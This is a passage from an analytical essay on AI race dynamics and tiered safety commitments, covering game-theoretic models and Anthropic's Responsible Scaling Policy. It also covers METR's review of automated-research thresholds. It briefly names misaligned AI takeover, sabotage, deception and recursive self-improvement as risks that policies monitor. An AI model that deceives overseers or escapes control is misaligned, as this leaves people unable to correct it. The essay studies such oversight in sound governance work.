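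It is uncertain whether that is true of states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that an American race could provoke China into one. If they are right, the United States still has some influence over whether China races.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of deploying first, and an equal split removes it. Making the leader liable for the damage stops the disaster from cancelling out when rivals compare payoffs, though nobody could collect the money after the worst disasters.

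### Two kinds of uncertainty

Roussel and colleagues model the choices of both rivals. Each of two states decides once whether to pause or race, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They divide the results into four "worlds". As the harm from a catastrophe rises, equally capable states move from Preemption, where only a race is stable, through Trust, a coordination game, to Safe Harmony, where both pause. In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

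The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest. It gives the cost as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Technological uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Subversion can occur only when one state is ahead of the other. For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, σ is 0.1 and the cost is 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses.

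More uncertainty, meaning a larger σ, makes a pause easier here. This is consistent with the experiments with hidden thresholds, because σ is unrelated to where danger starts. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas it acts as luck in the contest. The advantage a state gets from racing against one that pauses is 0.15/σ, so doubling σ halves that advantage and makes cutting corners less likely to bring victory. One of the states always wins, so the model never allows superintelligence to be impossible.

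In the rule for restraint, doubt about the value of more capability reduces the gain from continuing, while doubt about the threshold reduces the expected loss. If developers think one more unit of capability is worth 2.5 instead of 5, they will stop whenever W is less than 40 units. If they become less sure where the danger begins, W grows and the expected loss per unit shrinks. A government trying to encourage restraint would therefore want its rivals to doubt the benefits of racing and to be as sure as possible about where the danger lies.

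### Many dangers and no single step

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing could be bad even for the winner, so they reject the prisoners' dilemma that the case for racing often assumes. AGI might not bring the total dominance that its supporters expect, and a race could lead to war before anyone builds it. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but consider that certainty implausible.

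Their list of catastrophic risks also includes takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a gradual transfer of power to AI and an accumulation of smaller shocks. They argue that these risks are largely independent and could arise at different stages of development, including long after AGI exists. A developer that survived one would still face the others.

Several risks that each rise gradually can together rise steeply enough to deter rivals from advancing. Suppose five dangers would each do 100 units of damage, and the probability of each rises evenly from zero to certainty over the same 50 units of capability. Each danger then adds an expected loss of 2 per unit of capability, too little to outweigh a gain of 5, but together they add about 10. If the five ranges barely overlap, the combined loss per unit may never reach 5, and the argument for restraint is much weaker.

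A steep rise in combined risk could therefore make restraint stable even if no single danger has a sharp threshold, but rivals would still have to agree on where to stop.

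## Do tiered safety commitments assume that danger comes in steps?

Rival AI developers have not agreed on where to stop, but several have set their own thresholds. Their safety policies sort models into tiers and promise stricter safeguards at each higher tier. Tiers that determine a company's own safeguards mostly do not assume that models are safe below each threshold and dangerous above it. Thresholds meant to persuade rivals and governments to act come closer to assuming this, which would be a mistake if danger rises continuously.

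### One tier in full

Tiered policies consist of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

The capability, or "tripwire", is coaching an amateur through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The imagined amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the capability if its advice would give the amateur a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

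The ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and see how many produce a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead ask amateurs to do equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless agent. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, and turn the amateurs' questions into automated tests. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on biology. A model that fails the quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but passing it proves little. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with developers acting when test results indicate that the capability is close.

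The safeguards require the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and to store its weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

This example doesn't require danger to rise in steps. A model that gives an amateur a 9% chance of success is almost as dangerous as one that gives an 11% chance. It does assume that good safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and activated safeguards of this kind in May 2025, 20 months later. A company that started building them only after an attack would leave its models exposed for much of that time.

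Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for choosing where to put such lines. The danger should have a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after people respond to early incidents. Fraud may not qualify, because banks would improve detection after the first losses. Karnofsky's six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

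These criteria favour sudden catastrophes over slow damage. In the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments fit poorly where harm builds up over many small incidents. But the probability of a sudden catastrophe can still rise smoothly with capability, so even this preference doesn't assume a step in the risk curve.

### What triggers action

By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The table compares Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with the EU's rule and the early OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that Karnofsky describes. Those two companies have since revised their frameworks.

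| Framework | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds for what models can do or how people use them | Safeguards the company plans for itself, plus stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, as of 2024 | Ratings from low to critical in four risk categories | Deploy only if the rating after safeguards is medium or lower; develop further only if it is high or lower |
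| Google DeepMind, as of 2024 | Critical capability levels | Choose safeguards case by case; pause or add other protections if they aren't ready |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |

The EU's compute threshold is the easiest to check but the weakest indicator of danger, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. The early version of OpenAI's framework came closest to a limit on risk, because it rated models with their safeguards in place. A very capable model could get a low rating if its safeguards were good enough.

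Anthropic's four thresholds concern help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misaligned AI threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, as well as on its abilities. None of the four covers gradual disempowerment, which would be very hard to fit into an if-then commitment.

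### A speed limit is a line on a slope

A car at 51 km/h carries only 4% more energy into a crash than one at 50 km/h, so a 50 km/h speed limit doesn't mark a sudden jump in danger. The limit is still useful because driving faster is more dangerous, police can measure speed, and a number is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive carefully.

A capability threshold can work in the same way if risk rises with capability, tests can place a model fairly accurately, and safeguards come in packages. Packages matter because they give a reason to draw a line somewhere even on a perfectly smooth slope. Suppose a set of safeguards costs K a year and prevents a share s of the expected harm H. It is worth having when

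s × H > K

With a cost of $20 million and a share of 80%, that happens once expected harm passes $25 million a year.

Now suppose one model generation arrives each year, and each adds $10 million to the expected yearly harm. The third generation is the first to justify the package. A company that adopts it a year late loses $4 million on balance, because the delay saves $20 million in costs but allows $24 million of preventable harm. If harm had instead jumped from nothing to $100 million, a year's delay would have lost $60 million. Misplacing the line is therefore much more costly when harm jumps than when it rises gradually. In this respect, tiers suit gradual danger better than sudden danger, provided the company counts harm to other people as a cost.

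Risk from misuse probably rises with capability. This is less clear for risk from misalignment, because Anthropic's simulated hacking tests suggest that training matters as well as capability. A capability threshold for misalignment risk may therefore apply to the wrong models.

Some safeguards are worth little unless they are adopted together. Protecting a data centre against foreign spies, for example, requires many changes, because attackers look for the weakest point. Other safeguards can be strengthened gradually. A developer could make a filter slightly stricter, or have people review a larger share of a model's actions, without waiting for a threshold.

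Accurate testing is the weakest condition. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that reasoning holds only while progress stays smooth.

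### What happens between the lines, and at them

Fixed capability thresholds can require the same safeguards for models that pose very different levels of risk. If risk doubles with each model generation and the thresholds are three generations apart, a model just below the second threshold is nearly eight times as dangerous as one just above the first. More thresholds would narrow this gap, but each one needs its own tests and safeguards.

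Some dangers also have no formal tier. In February 2026, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy, which had listed them as a capability under assessment. Six weeks later it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's hacking ability. The company could evidently respond to a growing danger without a tier, but outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the response was strong enough or came too late.

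When crossing a threshold is expensive, a company also has a reason not to notice that it has crossed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, cite this incentive as one of the reasons for rewriting the policy. Under the old rules, declaring a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If risk rises continuously, a company that tests its own models and enforces its own rules can nearly always interpret the results as putting a model below the threshold.

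Anthropic's former threshold for automating entry-level research illustrates the problem. On 10 February 2026, the company said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

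Anthropic had not simply avoided the work, though it seems to have changed the standard partway through. Months earlier, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its statement.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic named its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

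Anthropic intended the tiers to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, and to mark moments when it could show its evidence to other companies and governments and ask them to act too. In the February 2026 post introducing Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that the tiers had largely achieved the first aim but not the second.

Within Anthropic, the policy succeeded with its third level, ASL-3. To meet that level, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and tightened its security against theft. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and the approach influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

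The external failure came from what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The company could turn on its own safeguards when in doubt, but it couldn't expect to persuade anyone else by citing its doubts.

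Ambiguity about whether a threshold has been crossed can make it fail as a signal to many companies, even if it works for one. A cautious company can act on a 30% chance that the threshold has been crossed, but rivals who would rather not act can cite the 70% chance that it hasn't. Players in the threshold games similarly stopped cooperating when the range of possible thresholds was too wide. The ambiguity doesn't show whether the risk itself rises sharply or continuously.

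Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would appeal both to people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and to people who think they may never arrive, since the second group would expect the commitments to require only some testing. That compromise breaks down when test results are unclear, because the two groups then resume their argument just as the commitment should take effect.

Drivers don't have to agree that danger starts at 50 for a speed limit to work, because somebody has the authority to choose the number. Rival AI developers have no such authority above them, and each can argue for a line just beyond its own next model. A clearly visible jump in danger could settle the argument. So the objection to tiers is strongest where companies rely on voluntary agreement, and it would be much weaker if a regulator drew the lines. Anthropic similarly writes in its current policy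 that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Dropping the implied pause

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety rules as a reason for rewriting the policy. It also said that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher tiers. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

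Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger security against attacks by states to the second. It also dropped the language that implied a pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

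Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but the argument also has the structure of a coordination game. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It also promises that if it is clearly in the lead and has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

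Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened the exception. Many people still read the commitment as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Some have since lost trust in the company's promises.

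Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. The implied pause had made releasing a badly protected model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have sent a far stronger signal than a report in which the company admits high risk and defends the release anyway. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They later saw the change more favourably because they thought a real pause had always been unlikely, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

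Critics can reasonably treat this history as a failure of conditional commitments. A company wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them, and dropped its most demanding commitment before having to fulfill it. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments, led the rewrite. But the record doesn't show that thresholds are useless when risk rises continuously. The promised ASL-3 safeguards exist, and the promise that failed depended on rivals doing the same.

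### A crossing declared in advance

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was soon a difficult test of the revised policy. The company considers the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress has reached, or is about to reach, twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

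In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July may well have crossed the threshold, and that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These conclusions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, the point at which to start taking more care.

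The measurements were far too imprecise to show which side of the line progress was on. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index found progress about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1, well below the line, to 2.9, well above it, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

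On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock prospectus that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to act on a forecast.

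Acting on a forecast makes sense when evidence arrives late. By the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test results. Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and any date. METR had access to some of the forecasts but couldn't publish them.

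The declaration also didn't trigger a sudden change in safeguards. Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, which AI systems search for threats, systematic checks for misalignment, and reports with outside review. The company had begun some of this work by April. Twenty days after the filing, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The plan doesn't list such a pause, so the company again did something that its tier had not prescribed.

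### Rules without a single line

A limit on risk itself would avoid having to choose a capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to work out capability thresholds. They say companies should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

In Karnofsky's example, one person a year makes a serious attempt to build a weapon with a model exactly at the tripwire. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10%. If society accepts a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000, the safeguards must stop 99.9% of attempts. If ten people try each year, the safeguards must stop 99.99%. The calculation replaces a vague demand for strong safeguards with a numerical target, but that target depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows well.

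Developers could also strengthen safeguards in proportion to the danger, as Anthropic's current policy does in places. While the risk from misaligned AI is merely plausible, the policy requires only a simple argument, such as that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy requires more, including restrictions on what the model can do, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. This approach suits risk that rises continuously, but it makes violations harder to prove, because an inspector can more easily check whether a company installed a required safeguard than whether its argument was strong enough.

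Regular reporting also covers risk that rises between thresholds. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company argues that rivals would create the same danger anyway, its board and an independent oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment through a chain of eight claims, and lists the possibility that capabilities or tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among its limitations. This format can handle either a gradual rise in risk or a sudden jump, provided that someone anticipates the jump.

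Models can improve a lot in six months, so Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The larger weakness is that a report doesn't oblige anyone to act. Anthropic sets most of its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact from the public version. It must get outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the research threshold, or when the oversight trust asks for it.

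The remaining option is to limit the speed of AI development itself. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development to accompany safeguards for individual models.

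A limit on the pace of AI progress doesn't require anyone to know where danger begins. If risk rises continuously, slower progress gives people more time to build defences at every level of capability. If there is a hidden threshold, it gives developers more time to find it. But regulators would have to measure the pace, and METR's best attempt, with months of access to one company's internal data, couldn't clearly distinguish a small acceleration from a near tripling.
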